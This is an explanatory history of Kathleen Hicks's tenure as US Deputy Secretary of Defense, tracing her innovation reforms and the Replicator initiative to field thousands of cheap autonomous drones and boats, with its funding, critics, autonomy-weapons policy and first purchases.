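# Kathleen Hicks's Defense Innovation Agenda and the Replicator Initiative

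## The problem Hicks set out to fix and the offices she built, 2021 to mid-2023

Kathleen Hicks was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon, from 2021 to January 2025. She spent much of that time trying to make the Department of Defense adopt new technology faster, especially from commercial companies. Her best-known effort, the Replicator Initiative, began in August 2023 with a promise to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within two years. These are systems such as drones and boats that operate themselves and are cheap enough for commanders to accept losing. By then she had tried a steering committee, new rules for data, a new office for artificial intelligence (AI) and a competition for experiments, and Replicator was partly a response to how those had gone.

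The deputy runs the department day to day. Only the Secretary and the deputy rank above all of its competing parts, and the deputy chairs the weekly meetings where senior leaders settle budgets and programs. Hicks had started at the department as a management intern in the 1990s and later held senior posts in strategy and policy. The fullest inside account of her tenure is *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), which she wrote with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman. It is detailed and useful, but Hicks and Sherman are assessing their own work, so independent audits carry extra weight where they exist.

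### How the US military buys equipment

A purchase normally starts with a requirement, a formal statement of what a new system must be able to do. A military service, such as the Navy, then sets up a program to develop and buy the system, and has to win a place for it in the budget. Insiders call a budgeted program a "program of record". Planning, budgeting and getting the money from Congress take about two years. By the summer of 2023, the department had already sent Congress its budget for the fiscal year starting that October, so a new idea had to wait for the next request, for the year starting in October 2024.

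Officials who don't want to wait can ask to "reprogram" money, or move it from one approved purpose to another, but Congress has to agree to transfers above a certain amount. A large contractor with other programs can wait out these delays, but a start-up that depends on its investors' money may run out first.

Hicks and Sherman describe several places where promising technology stalls, though people in the field usually speak of a single "valley of death". One lies between basic research and advanced development, another between a prototype and a program of record, and a third between an established program and production in useful numbers. A technology can get through one and stall in the next because each transition needs a new decision and often a new source of money.

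In her *Keynote Address at the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security* in May 2023, Hicks said, "There should be a valley of death, and probably more than one." She reasoned that many ideas turn out to be bad and the military shouldn't buy all of them. But she complained that the existing valleys selected for the wrong things. Good solutions stalled because they had no budget line, while established suppliers had an unfair advantage over newcomers.

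Late budgets make this worse. When Congress has not passed a budget by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. The freeze does the most damage to programs that are trying to start or grow. A program that had no budget line the year before has no funding to carry over, and one that planned to go from ten units to a hundred has money for about ten. Hicks and Sherman calculate that the department spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions between 2011 and 2023, well over a third of the period.

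Hicks pleaded with Congress about that but could do little else. Most appropriators (the legislators who control spending) also rejected her requests for more freedom to move money. The department's congressional experts warned that nobody on Capitol Hill would take further reform seriously until the Pentagon was making full use of the powers it already had. That advice shaped her first two years, which she spent almost entirely on fixing problems inside the department.

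### The steering group and its map of barriers

Hicks began by ordering the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up and chair an Innovation Steering Group. She did this in a memo of March 11, the Department of Defense's *Governance Structure for Deputy Secretary Managed Processes* (2021). The group was to advise the leadership on science, technology and "technology transition", which means moving technology from the laboratory to the field. It had no budget and could not order a military service to buy anything. Its business reached Hicks's main decision-making meeting only "by exception".

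Hicks and Sherman call it the first department-wide "4-star level" body of its kind. The original paperwork doesn't support the rank. In the March memo Hicks listed the group among bodies at three-star level, and in the Department of Defense's *DoD Senior Governance Framework* (2021), a directive she signed that November, she placed it in a "supporting tier" below the forums she chaired herself. The four-star label fits the later version better, after she and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took over as co-chairs in 2023. (That version lasted until a reorganization in January 2026, when, as MeriTalk reported, the department eliminated it.)

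Heidi Shyu, the under secretary who chaired the original group, also led its most substantial project, a map of how technology moves through the department and where it gets stuck. Hicks told a conference in June 2022 that, to her knowledge, nobody had made one before, "which surprises me", Federal News Network reported. Accounts differ on when the work began. Hicks and Sherman put Shyu's assignment in 2021. Carberry's *Companies Ask if Pentagon's Innovation Ecosystem Is Getting Out of Hand*, an August 2023 article in the trade magazine *National Defense*, dates the mapping project to May 2022. *Structuring Change to Last* (2024), a Department of Defense fact sheet on its innovation work, gives November 2022. The three dates seem to mark stages of one effort, from the assignment to the survey to a campaign to fix the problems the survey had found.

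Shyu started by asking businesses of various sizes what made the Pentagon hard to work with. Her staff sorted the answers into six groups (funding, contracting, structure and planning, information gaps, security, and transition) and matched each with an outcome the department wanted and an official responsible for it.

The 2024 fact sheet puts the number of barriers they found at "nearly 50", and the 2026 history puts it at "more than 40". These figures may not conflict, since any number from 41 to 49 fits both. The count also depends on how the staff grouped the complaints, because the department describes each "pain point" as standing for a variety of separate obstructions. The number of barriers removed would be a better measure, but Hicks and Sherman are less exact about it. They report progress on the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, on the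 backlog of industry security clearances, and on training for acquisition staff.

In 2023, outsiders still found the department's innovation offices hard to navigate. The department had built a website to guide newcomers, and Carberry found 269 organizations, consortia, laboratories and other entries listed on it. Alexis Lasselle Ross, a former Army acquisition official, told the magazine that some companies found these offices did little more than refer them elsewhere and had limited money to help. The House Armed Services Committee complained of "unchecked proliferation" and demanded a plan to consolidate. A Pentagon official replied, in effect, that the services' innovation offices were growing to meet demand and did not need to be cut back. Hicks had partly agreed with the critics in her May speech, when she suggested that the real problem might be adopting innovations rather than producing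 them. Helping companies find the right office would not solve that problem, because someone would still have to buy their products.

### Data and the Chief Digital and AI Office

Hicks moved faster on data, where she could issue orders. The military's data sits in many separate systems that were never meant to work together, so AI tools can do little with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that analysts in large operations centers read information off several displays and type it by hand into yet another system, a practice nicknamed "swivel chair" analysis.

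On May 5, 2021 Hicks issued five "data decrees" in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). They required the department's components to:

- share data as widely as possible, on the principle that it belongs to the whole department;
- list their data in a common catalog;
- let other systems read it automatically, through interfaces built on industry-standard, non-proprietary technology;
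- store it so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software;
- protect it with the best security practices in industry.

The Chief Data Officer gained access to all department data and a role in settling disputes over sharing it. But the services and commands still ran the systems that held the data, and the memo that granted these powers did not provide money to rewrite those systems.

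The more hands-on AI and Data Acceleration initiative followed on June 21. Under the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021), Hicks sent small teams of data specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function. The first teams had 90 days to arrive. A separate group of AI experts was to follow by the end of the year with tools for combining sensor data and planning operations. The teams were to spread software that already worked to the headquarters that needed it most, rather than develop more.

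Hicks then merged the offices doing this work. On December 8, 2021, she created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and an office to support it (both called CDAO), effective February 1, 2022. The main predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the department had founded on June 27, 2018. The merger also included the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer's staff and Advana, the department's central data and analytics platform. The department's 2024 fact sheet also lists Project Maven, an older military AI project, though neither founding memo mentions it.

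John Sherman initially ran the office as acting head. Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at Lyft, became its first permanent chief in 2022. Radha Plumb, a former chief of staff to Hicks, succeeded Martell.

The CDAO had strong formal authority. It reported directly to Hicks (her successor moved it down a level in August 2025). The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) gave it access to all department data, special hiring powers and the acquisition authority of the old AI center. It could request waivers from department rules, but other officials decided whether to grant them. Because of a 2019 law, the Chief Data Officer still had to report through the Chief Information Officer, even though the Chief Data Officer's staff now belonged to the CDAO.

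That overlap caused trouble, as the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found when it examined the office's work on AI strategy and policy. Hicks had wanted a formal charter by June 1, 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's staff disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was in charge of it. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four offices that had merged, and the draft charter and its companion instruction would have corrected six of them. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff.

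The CDAO disputed part of this, replying that it had been working from written guidance for its 2023 AI strategy all along, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation after seeing the final version. The CDAO acknowledged that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, which it blamed on the department's silos. The evaluation is solid evidence of muddled authority, but it doesn't show whether the office's software was any good, because the evaluators dropped that half of their plan to concentrate on policy.

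The office's most important operational work was on joint command and control. This concept, which dates from 2019, involves connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, and later across allied forces. In January 2023 the CDAO relaunched the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials with a new round every 90 days. In February 2024 the department announced a "minimum viable capability", a first version good enough to use, and by that August the Indo-Pacific, Central and European combatant commands were using it. Hicks and Sherman consider this the clearest return on the early spending on data and AI.

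GAO's auditors, who interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, were much less impressed with the larger effort. In January 2023 GAO found that the department had not yet decided which existing systems would take part. In April 2025 GAO found that the department still had no framework to guide investment or track progress, and warned that the services and commands would keep building their own projects largely in isolation. Overly strict classification of data was a major obstacle. The leaders of the team coordinating the effort, which the CDAO co-chaired, told the auditors that such problems were outside their purview.

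Both accounts can be right, since a first version can work at three headquarters even if the overall effort is disorganized. But without measurable goals, nobody could say how far the "minimum" was from the finished system. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found a similar gap in a narrower project, the Air Force's system for connecting US commands with partner networks, which had no clearly defined standard for its minimum release.

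Hicks ordered the creation of Task Force Lima in August 2023 to analyze tools that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and integrate them across the department. Officials listed the task force among their achievements in their fact sheet a year later, but didn't name any tool it had put into use.

### Experiments, pathfinders and the Defense Innovation Unit

Hicks and Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin also tackled the valleys of death directly. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which Austin established in October 2021, addressed the step from prototype to usable capability. Despite its name, the reserve was a competition, "not a program, nor a fund", as Hicks put it. The services and other components proposed experiments that involved more than one service, and officials judged them against the department's concept of how US forces would fight together in a major war.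 The winners got money in the annual budget without having to cut their other spending, which gave the services a reason to cooperate. Officials chose almost three dozen of the hundreds of proposals in the first round, and Congress provided more than $270 million for them in December 2022. The money still came through the ordinary budget, so the reserve could make competition for funding fairer but could not shorten the wait much.

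Of the first 23 projects that went through field tests, the services took up nine, or 39%, for further development and production, though troops did not necessarily have the equipment yet. The best-known success is a Marine Corps targeting system that, by the department's estimate, arrived five years sooner. Hicks had said beforehand that some projects would fail and that fielding all of them would be a waste of money, and by that standard a rate near 100% would have been suspicious. But the 39% rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the services take up experiments that never went through the reserve.

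The Competitive Advantage Pathfinders, which began in April 2022, focused instead on existing programs. The team, soon led by William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, picked programs that looked valuable but were missing their budget or schedule targets, and removed obstacles to their progress. One was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Navy couldn't update with newer technology because of rigid funding and a fixed acquisition strategy. Hicks hoped to deliver the improved missile two years earlier. Another pathfinder adapted a system that already protected Navy ships for use on an Army vehicle.

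The department reports that the first six pathfinders saved two to four years on average. Hicks and Sherman give the same figure, but they take it from the department's fact sheet, so they don't independently confirm it. The figure also depends on an estimate of how long the programs would otherwise have taken, and officials had picked those programs because they looked promising. The sample was small, and each program needed backing from the top of the department, which is always in short supply. Still, the pathfinders impressed the people around Hicks. In June 2023, when her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, began sketching what became Replicator, she drew on the pathfinders' speed and success compared with the slower campaign against system-wide barriers.

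The last piece was the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into military use. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, launched it in 2015 as an outpost to the technology industry. DIU publishes a military problem, invites companies to propose solutions and signs prototype contracts under faster rules than ordinary procurement. For some years it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials thought this arrangement had "impeded its influence". In April 2023 Austin had DIU's director report directly to him, and Congress later made this a legal requirement.

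Austin gave the job to Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, and asked for a plan within 90 days. Beck's plan, which became known as "DIU 3.0", was to place DIU staff inside combatant commands to learn the commands' needs, concentrate on fewer and larger problems, and get the department's many innovation offices to work together. Under Beck, DIU also began requiring every project to have a "pathway to scale", normally a partner service able to carry it into wider use.

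That requirement concerned the unit's main weakness. In the May 2025 testimony *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (misdated 2024 on its cover), Beck counted 531 prototype awards since DIU's founding, worth $2.4 billion, or about $4.5 million each. Beck said 56% of completed projects had "transitioned", but DIU counts any successful prototype that leads to a production or service contract with a government body, however small the order. DIU still needed a military service with money in its budget to buy in the thousands. In mid-2023, Hicks and Sherman considered this gap between a working prototype and mass production the most vexing valley of death.

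## How Replicator was designed, announced and attacked, June to December 2023

In June 2023 Shanaberger advised Hicks to put the department's senior leaders behind one big bet that could produce results soon. Hicks and Sherman recall that Shanaberger first presented it as a "Trojan Horse", and that people later called it "The Thing". The theory was that working toward a single urgent goal with a deadline would force the department to remove barriers that two years of general reform had only begun to lower. The department could then repeat the process on another problem.

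Hicks and Sherman describe the usual process as a gauntlet of officials, any of whom can stop a program but none of whom can ensure its success. Hicks wanted all of them to answer to the same deadline. An official told to speed up approvals in general can agree and change little. That is harder when a particular drone has to reach a particular command by a certain month and the deputy secretary wants to know who is holding it up.

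Hicks had in mind a precedent from the Iraq war, when Secretary of Defense Robert Gates forced through the purchase of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, by his own account without the support of a single senior official. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But Gates had almost unlimited money and a product that was ready to buy, and the department's routine methods didn't change. Gates also ran a central task force for surveillance equipment, but Hicks and Sherman think it had little lasting effect on the services' own buying offices.

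Hicks therefore decided to leave the buying to the services. Senate appropriators also pushed her toward this in a July 2023 report, in which they objected to giving the department "blanket authority" to start programs outside the normal budget review and favored keeping acquisition decisions with the services.

### Why cheap autonomous systems

Hicks chose attritable autonomy mainly because of China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops, which planners call mass. Cheap uncrewed systems could increase American numbers without adding crews, and China would have to use expensive weapons to shoot them down. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, had already put such systems at the top of the list of what it wanted DIU to accelerate.

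She also thought the services had been too slow to adopt drones. Gates had struggled to persuade the Air Force that the Predator belonged in its future. More than five years later, Hicks watched the Navy lower its requirements for a planned carrier-based surveillance and strike drone, which later became a refueling tanker. Hicks and Sherman allow that both decisions may have been right for that aircraft. Congress had been pressing for drones even longer. In his written testimony to the House, *DOD's Replicator Program*, William Greenwalt (2023) recalls that the 2001 defense authorization act set a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, which the department missed by a wide margin.

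Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had long argued for cheap precision weapons in large numbers, led the team that checked whether enough usable systems existed. The team looked for programs and prototypes that the services had already funded or had included in their 2024 budget request. That work led to the goal of "multiple thousands" of systems in multiple domains within 18 to 24 months. Counting from the end of August 2023, the deadline fell between late February and late August 2025, after the next presidential inauguration.

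Hicks also saw the five-year spending plan that would begin in October 2024 as the administration's last big chance to put money into autonomy. Congress would be more likely to fund autonomy if lawmakers could already see progress.

### The charter and the parallel approvals

In a charter dated August 28, 2023, Hicks raised the steering group to her own level, with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as co-chair. The group would concentrate on one "operational gap" at a time, over 18 months. A gap had to meet four conditions:

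- it was a key operational problem for the services fighting together;
- work on it was not advancing at the speed and scale needed;
- forces needed a solution in less than one full cycle of the department's multi-year spending plan;
- emerging commercial technology might speed up the work.

Under the charter, the co-chairs would choose a topic at the start of each 18-month sprint and list the barriers they expected to have to remove. The services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's staff all reviewed the charter before Hicks issued it, but she kept the name Replicator and the choice of attritable autonomy out of it. Hicks and Sherman write that all the principals had concurred with the concept, which can only mean that they had agreed to the procedure.

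The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2023) describes Replicator as "a DoD-wide process". Replicator did not have a new office or budget line. The steering group met quarterly to make decisions, and Beck's working group met about monthly to deal with problems in between. DIU staff acted as the "engine room", finding what was delaying a system and bringing together the people who could fix it. The services nominated systems and bought them through their own acquisition offices.

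Outsiders found this hard to follow. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in October that DIU would buy the vehicles and hand them over to the services (House Armed Services Committee, *Can It Work?*, 2024). Hicks and Sherman say otherwise, and their account better matches what Hicks said at the time about using the services' existing programs. DIU did issue solicitations to companies and had some flexible money of its own, which may explain the confusion.

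The steering group first met under its new chairs on September 28, 2023. (The 2026 history mistakenly gives the year as 2025.) Some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing anything. One wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't conflict with the service's other modernization plans. Several combatant commands brought lists of systems they had already tried out.

The group then had less than three months to make its first selection. Normally a combatant command states a need, the Joint Staff checks it and a service confirms that a proposed system meets it, with a memo passing from one office to the next. This process can take one or two years. For Replicator, officials from all three made these decisions on a secure call. While they matched systems to needs, other teams estimated how many units each factory could produce and at what price, and looked for existing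 contracts that the services could use. Budget staff added up the cost and searched for money to cover any shortfall.

Hicks later insisted that this was different from "concurrency", the notorious practice of starting production before a design is finished. Her teams were overlapping the paperwork for systems that were supposed to be mature already. The method depended on senior people being available to settle disputes, so it would be harder to use on dozens of programs at once.

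### What Hicks promised in public

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28 in "The Urgency to Innovate", a speech at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. She argued that the United States had rarely relied on matching an enemy's numbers alone. MilitarySpot reported that she promised to counter China's buildup with "mass of our own", using autonomous systems that cost less, put fewer people in danger and take less time to update. ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks* quotes her describing such systems as "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023) mistakenly presented "more ships. More missiles. More people" as the American plan, when Hicks was describing China's advantage.

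Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, gave the same conference a more specific measure, "1,000 targets for 24 hours." Kelley Beaucar Vlahos, a critic writing for *Responsible Statecraft*, took this to mean launching 1,000 drones in a day. She thought the plan sounded a bit like science fiction, and that the defense executives in the room must have been thinking about the money they could make.

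The draft speech had grown so long that Hicks moved much of the detail to another speech, "Unpacking the Replicator Initiative", which she gave on September 6. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) quotes her as saying, "Replicator is not a new program of record." She said it would create no new bureaucracy and need no new money in fiscal year 2024. It would work by focusing leaders' attention on "a singular operational challenge". Hicks asked the audience to imagine solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground robots carrying supplies, satellites too numerous to destroy and flocks of aircraft launched by troops or from larger planes. She offered these as illustrations and had not yet chosen any systems.

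Hicks was more concrete at a breakfast with reporters on November 21 (Defense Writers Group, 2023). Asked how anyone could track an initiative with no contract competition to follow, she said the test was whether the department fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She added that her teams were looking for programs that needed help and would leave healthy ones alone. So to know what Replicator had achieved, one would also need to know how many of those systems the services would have bought anyway.

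### Surprise and secrecy

The announcement shocked much of the Pentagon. Hicks had consulted Austin, Grady and a circle of trusted officials, but the front offices of the service secretaries received the full speech only the evening before. A venture capitalist compared the effect to "a really, really strong sucker punch". Hicks and Sherman say the secrecy was deliberate, because they had seen officials delay or water down other leaders' ideas and there would be no going back after a public announcement.

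Hicks saw the internal complaints only as evidence of the business-as-usual culshe was trying to change. That explanation is too convenient, because it treats any objection as proof that she was right. Some service leaders had a practical grievance, because they had no chance to discuss a plan they would have to carry out with their own staff and budgets. Still, they nominated systems in time for December.

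The department kept Replicator's contents secret for much longer. Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the October hearing, complained that lawmakers, companies and the public still had no details almost two months after the launch. Greenwalt warned that companies need to know what the department will buy before they invest in factories, and that withholding this information would use up time in an already short schedule.

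Hicks replied in November that part of the purpose was to "create dilemmas for China", and that she had briefed Congress in classified sessions. She said she might never announce the chosen systems. Asked about government secrecy in general, she conceded that the department "does overclassify".

Hicks and Sherman cite a Chinese state television segment, which showed a hologram of Hicks in the studio days after the launch, as validation of their approach. The segment shows that Beijing was paying attention, but it is little evidence of deterrence. Clark told the subcommittee that an announcement might lower Chinese leaders' confidence, but that the effect would fade unless real systems followed. The silence was partly administrative, because DIU had no authority to classify information. Officials had to find another office to write the security rules, and finished them only in the spring of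 2024.

### The money and the missiles

"The money is in the programs," Hicks told the reporters who asked where the funding would come from. She meant that the services already had budget lines for some attritable systems and that her teams would speed those up, adding funds in the 2025 budget where necessary. She expected the systems to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, rather than millions, and the total to be "something like less than .5 percent of the defense budget". (A moment later the transcript has "less than five percent", which appears to be a mistake.)

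That ceiling, about $4 billion a year, was too high to be very informative. Her team privately estimated that the program would cost $500 million a year for two years. That $1 billion would buy 5,000 systems at $200,000 each, with nothing left for testing or software, but only 2,000 at $500,000 each. So the goal was affordable in theory, provided that Hicks kept the systems cheap.

Greenwalt saw a different danger in relying on existing funds. A service might use Replicator to promote complicated technology that was far from ready, or hide a program that was ready for fear that it would not be selected and would lose its money to someone else's program. Hicks answered that the services would learn to cooperate once they saw money going to ideas that fitted the strategy. She cited the Marine Corps, whose redesign of its forces had won funding and her support.

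Gallagher worried mainly about missiles. He wanted the department to focus on weapons it knew it needed in the Pacific, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, and feared they would become "bill payers" for drones. Clark agreed that the risk was real because money in munitions accounts is comparatively easy to move. But when another member asked him to choose, he said he would give up a few missiles to get the drone programs going. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, would have taken the money from ground forces and older short-range aircraft instead.

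Hicks said she had personally assured Gallagher that she would not take money from long-range weapons "critical to the fight". She said drones would complement those weapons, "and it is not a lot of money". Nobody outside the classified briefings could check this promise until the department named its funding sources the following year.

### Whether the ordinary system could deliver

Greenwalt liked the idea of Replicator but doubted it would succeed. In his testimony he counted two to three years to approve a requirement, three to get it into a budget, almost two to run a competition, and 18 to 24 months to build a production line. That adds up to about nine years. He concluded that Replicator would "undoubtedly fail" unless Hicks took it outside the normal acquisition and budget rules.

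Hicks was trying to do nearly the opposite by choosing programs that already had requirements and funding, which let her skip most of those years while leaving the rules in place. She and Greenwalt disagreed less than it seemed, because he also wanted the department to use faster contracting powers that Congress had already granted, and she mentioned some of them approvingly in November. But her approach meant that in its first year Replicator could mostly only speed up things the services had already thought of.

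Replicator also did little about the supply chain. Drone makers had told Greenwalt that many of their parts came from outside the United States and its allies, and Clark said industry was not ready to produce at the pace Hicks wanted. Scharre noted that Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month. He said that even if Hicks fully met her goal, matching Ukraine's output would be years away.

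Clark's most basic objection was to the goal of matching China's mass. He thought this would fail because China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. He wanted systems that could work together in ways Chinese planners hadn't prepared for, which is mainly a software problem. Hicks largely agreed in November, describing the vehicle as little more than a "bus" for the technology it carried and saying that software and resistance to jamming needed a lot of work. But the public goal was still a number of vehicles, which the department could meet with thousands of drones that didn't work together.

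At the November breakfast, a reporter also pointed out that fast-moving projects like Replicator depend on constant attention from leaders who eventually leave. Hicks, who left office 14 months later, answered that "leadership will always matter" and that better incentives would help.

### Autonomous weapons and human responsibility

Some of the systems Hicks described would carry only sensors or supplies, but others could carry weapons, which made Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, relevant. The policy dates from 2012, and Hicks approved an updated version in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

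The policy allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve every strike. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must go through realistic testing and legal review. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must also approve them before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships from incoming attacks. As deputy secretary, Hicks set Replicator's deadline and could also waive the senior review, one of the main checks on the program, if the military need was urgent.

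Campaigners against autonomous weapons had long complained that "appropriate" could mean almost anything. Large swarms made them more worried that an operator nominally in charge of hundreds of drones could not really judge each attack. Clark raised a more practical concern. He told the House subcommittee that the updated rules would require Replicator's managers to build complicated controls, so that operators had a chance to decide whether a system used lethal force, and to keep updating the software after fielding.

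Hicks had said at the launch that the systems would follow the department's ethical approach to AI. She said publicly in 2023 that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. In November she presented a new AI strategy. Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Hicks said the main reason to adopt AI "responsibly and at speed" was to improve decision-making, and that the United States was not seeking an AI arms race with China.

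None of this fully answered the campaigners' objection. A commander can be held responsible for an attack without having chosen the target or even known what it was. Any real protection would depend on how each weapon worked and how it had performed in tests. Hicks was keeping the list of systems secret, so outsiders could not tell which, if any, would select their own targets.

### The first selection

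In December Hicks went to DIU's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for off-the-record meetings with technology executives. She came back pleased and told Sherman, "People want to work with us." The following weekend *Politico* ran an article whose headline called the plans "disorganized and confusing". According to Hicks and Sherman, at least three executives from the Replicator meeting had complained to the reporter anonymously. The article also included supportive quotes from two leading Republicans in Congress.

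Several chief executives called Beck to say that the article was misleading. Christian Brose, a senior executive at Anduril, a defense company that sells autonomous systems, publicly told the anonymous critics to help or be quiet, in stronger language. He was not a neutral judge, and Hicks and Sherman say little to answer the complaint itself. The critics had reason to be confused, because nearly four months after the launch Hicks still had not said what the department would buy or how companies could compete to supply it.

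That same week, shortly before Christmas, she approved the first batch of systems for Replicator 1, on schedule and without announcing it. She sent some of the other nominations back for more development and analysis, and these later joined the second batch.

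## Money, deliveries and Hicks's public defense, 2024 to January 2025

When Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, she had no new budget to buy them. Fiscal year 2024 had begun in October, but Congress did not pass the defense budget until March. Her team had planned on roughly the amounts that the appropriations committees had already approved, but could not spend that money under the continuing resolution.

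The department turned to reprogramming, sending Congress a request on January 31 that included Replicator, according to Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator*. Hicks and Sherman say the department offered "clean sources", meaning accounts that were spending too slowly and had money to spare. These accounts would pay for most of the first tranche.

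Normally four committees would have reviewed the request, which can take a long time. To move faster, Senate appropriators cancelled the money in the accounts the department had offered, then appropriated it again for Replicator in the budget bill they were already finishing. Hicks and Sherman see this as perhaps the best sign that their careful dealings with the Senate had worked. That seems fair, since the same committee had objected the previous summer to letting the department freely start programs outside the budget cycle.

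Hicks's answer in 2023, "the money is in the programs", was only partly right. As she had promised, Replicator did not add to the total budget, but most of the money for the first tranche came out of other accounts. Hicks and Sherman insist that they never considered taking it from high-priority weapons, which Gallagher had feared they would do. They don't list the accounts, so readers have to take their word that the sources were "less-vital".

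In the statement accompanying the 2024 budget, Congress acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator without identifying the budget lines. According to Hicks and Sherman, the department and Congress had agreed to publish only an approximate figure, smaller than the real total, because the lines would have revealed what kinds of systems Hicks was buying. In May the department announced that it had secured about $500 million for the year, in a release that Seapower reprinted as *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024).

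The same budget gave DIU $983 million for 2024, about 5% less than the House had wanted but a large sum for an office whose prototype awards over its first decade totaled $2.4 billion. House appropriators had proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" for DIU to manage. Hicks considered it as a source of money for Replicator but kept quiet about this, partly because Senate appropriators tended to resist funds run from the Secretary's office. DIU spent some of its money on Replicator, but the $983 million was not the initiative's budget.

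### How big a commitment it was

Hicks gave the first public estimate of Replicator's cost on March 11, 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that she expected to spend around $500 million in fiscal 2024 and the same in fiscal 2025, which she called "sort of the sum total of what we anticipate". She described Replicator as a pathfinder and said the larger investment would come afterward, when the military services bought autonomous systems through their own programs.

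Michael McCord, the department's comptroller, said the 2025 money was already in the budget request but wouldn't say where. Even officials seem to have found this confusing. *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024) reports that the Navy's deputy for budget told journalists several times that his service's request included Replicator funds, and that a spokesman later said the deputy had "conflated" them with money for other projects. The Air Force said it would spend nothing on Replicator in the coming fiscal year.

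Replicator's $500 million was roughly 0.06% of the 2025 defense request of about $850 billion. ExecutiveGov's *President Biden Requests $850B for FY25 Defense Budget; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* lists other innovation spending in the same request, including $1.8 billion for AI and $450 million for the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, Hicks's earlier competition for experiments. Replicator was therefore about the same size as the reserve, which got far less attention.

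In their history, Hicks and Sherman quote her as putting the cost at "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget", which would be over $4 billion a year, more than eight times the real figure. They cite the November 2023 breakfast with reporters, but the official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*, has "something like less than 0.5 percent", so they misquote a ceiling as an estimate. She may also have had a wider category in mind, because when the reporter asked whether the percentage was for Replicator, she replied with a figure for spending "in this space in general".

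The second half of the $1 billion was less secure than the first. It was still only a request when Hicks left office in January 2025, because Congress never passed a regular defense budget for fiscal 2025.

### What the department bought

The department announced part of the first tranche on May 6, 2024, more than four months after Hicks had approved it. Officials used some of that time to write the classification rules and check the cybersecurity of the companies involved, since Chinese and Russian hackers were likely to target any company the department named. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the tranche included uncrewed boats, aerial drones and defenses against drones. The department named only one product, the Switchblade 600, which the Army had put forward.

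The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target, then hits it and explodes. According to TWZ's *Switchblade 600 kamikaze drone is the first named Replicator program weapon* (2024), it launches from a tube, flies for about 40 minutes and carries the same warhead as the Javelin anti-tank missile. Ukrainian forces had already used it against Russian armor. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, says in *AV's Switchblade 600 Selected for Tranche 1* (2024) that troops can carry it on foot.

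The Switchblade was a sensible choice for a program that had to move quickly, because the weapon worked and the factory existed. But it was very different from the solar-powered sensor pods and flocks of aircraft that Hicks had asked her audience to imagine in September 2023. A Switchblade is "attritable" in the same sense as a missile, since every successful attack uses one up.

Hicks approved the second tranche in the summer of 2024, and the department announced it on November 13. She had sent some of these systems back for more work in December 2023, but most were new. They included cheap long-range strike weapons and small drones for Army companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. This time, whoever nominated a system had to find the money for it. Hicks and Sherman say the rule was meant to give the services a stake in the result and did not deter them. It was a better test of the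 services' commitment than the first tranche had been, though DIU made the requirement less demanding by paying for the initial solicitations for almost all of these systems.

Software was exempt from the rule. The second tranche put much more emphasis on it than the first, and Hicks and Sherman name three functions:

- resilient communications, to keep drones in contact with each other and their operators when an enemy is jamming the signals;
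- command and control, to let people direct many vehicles without flying each one separately;
- collaborative autonomy, to let vehicles of different types divide up a task and adjust when some of them are lost.
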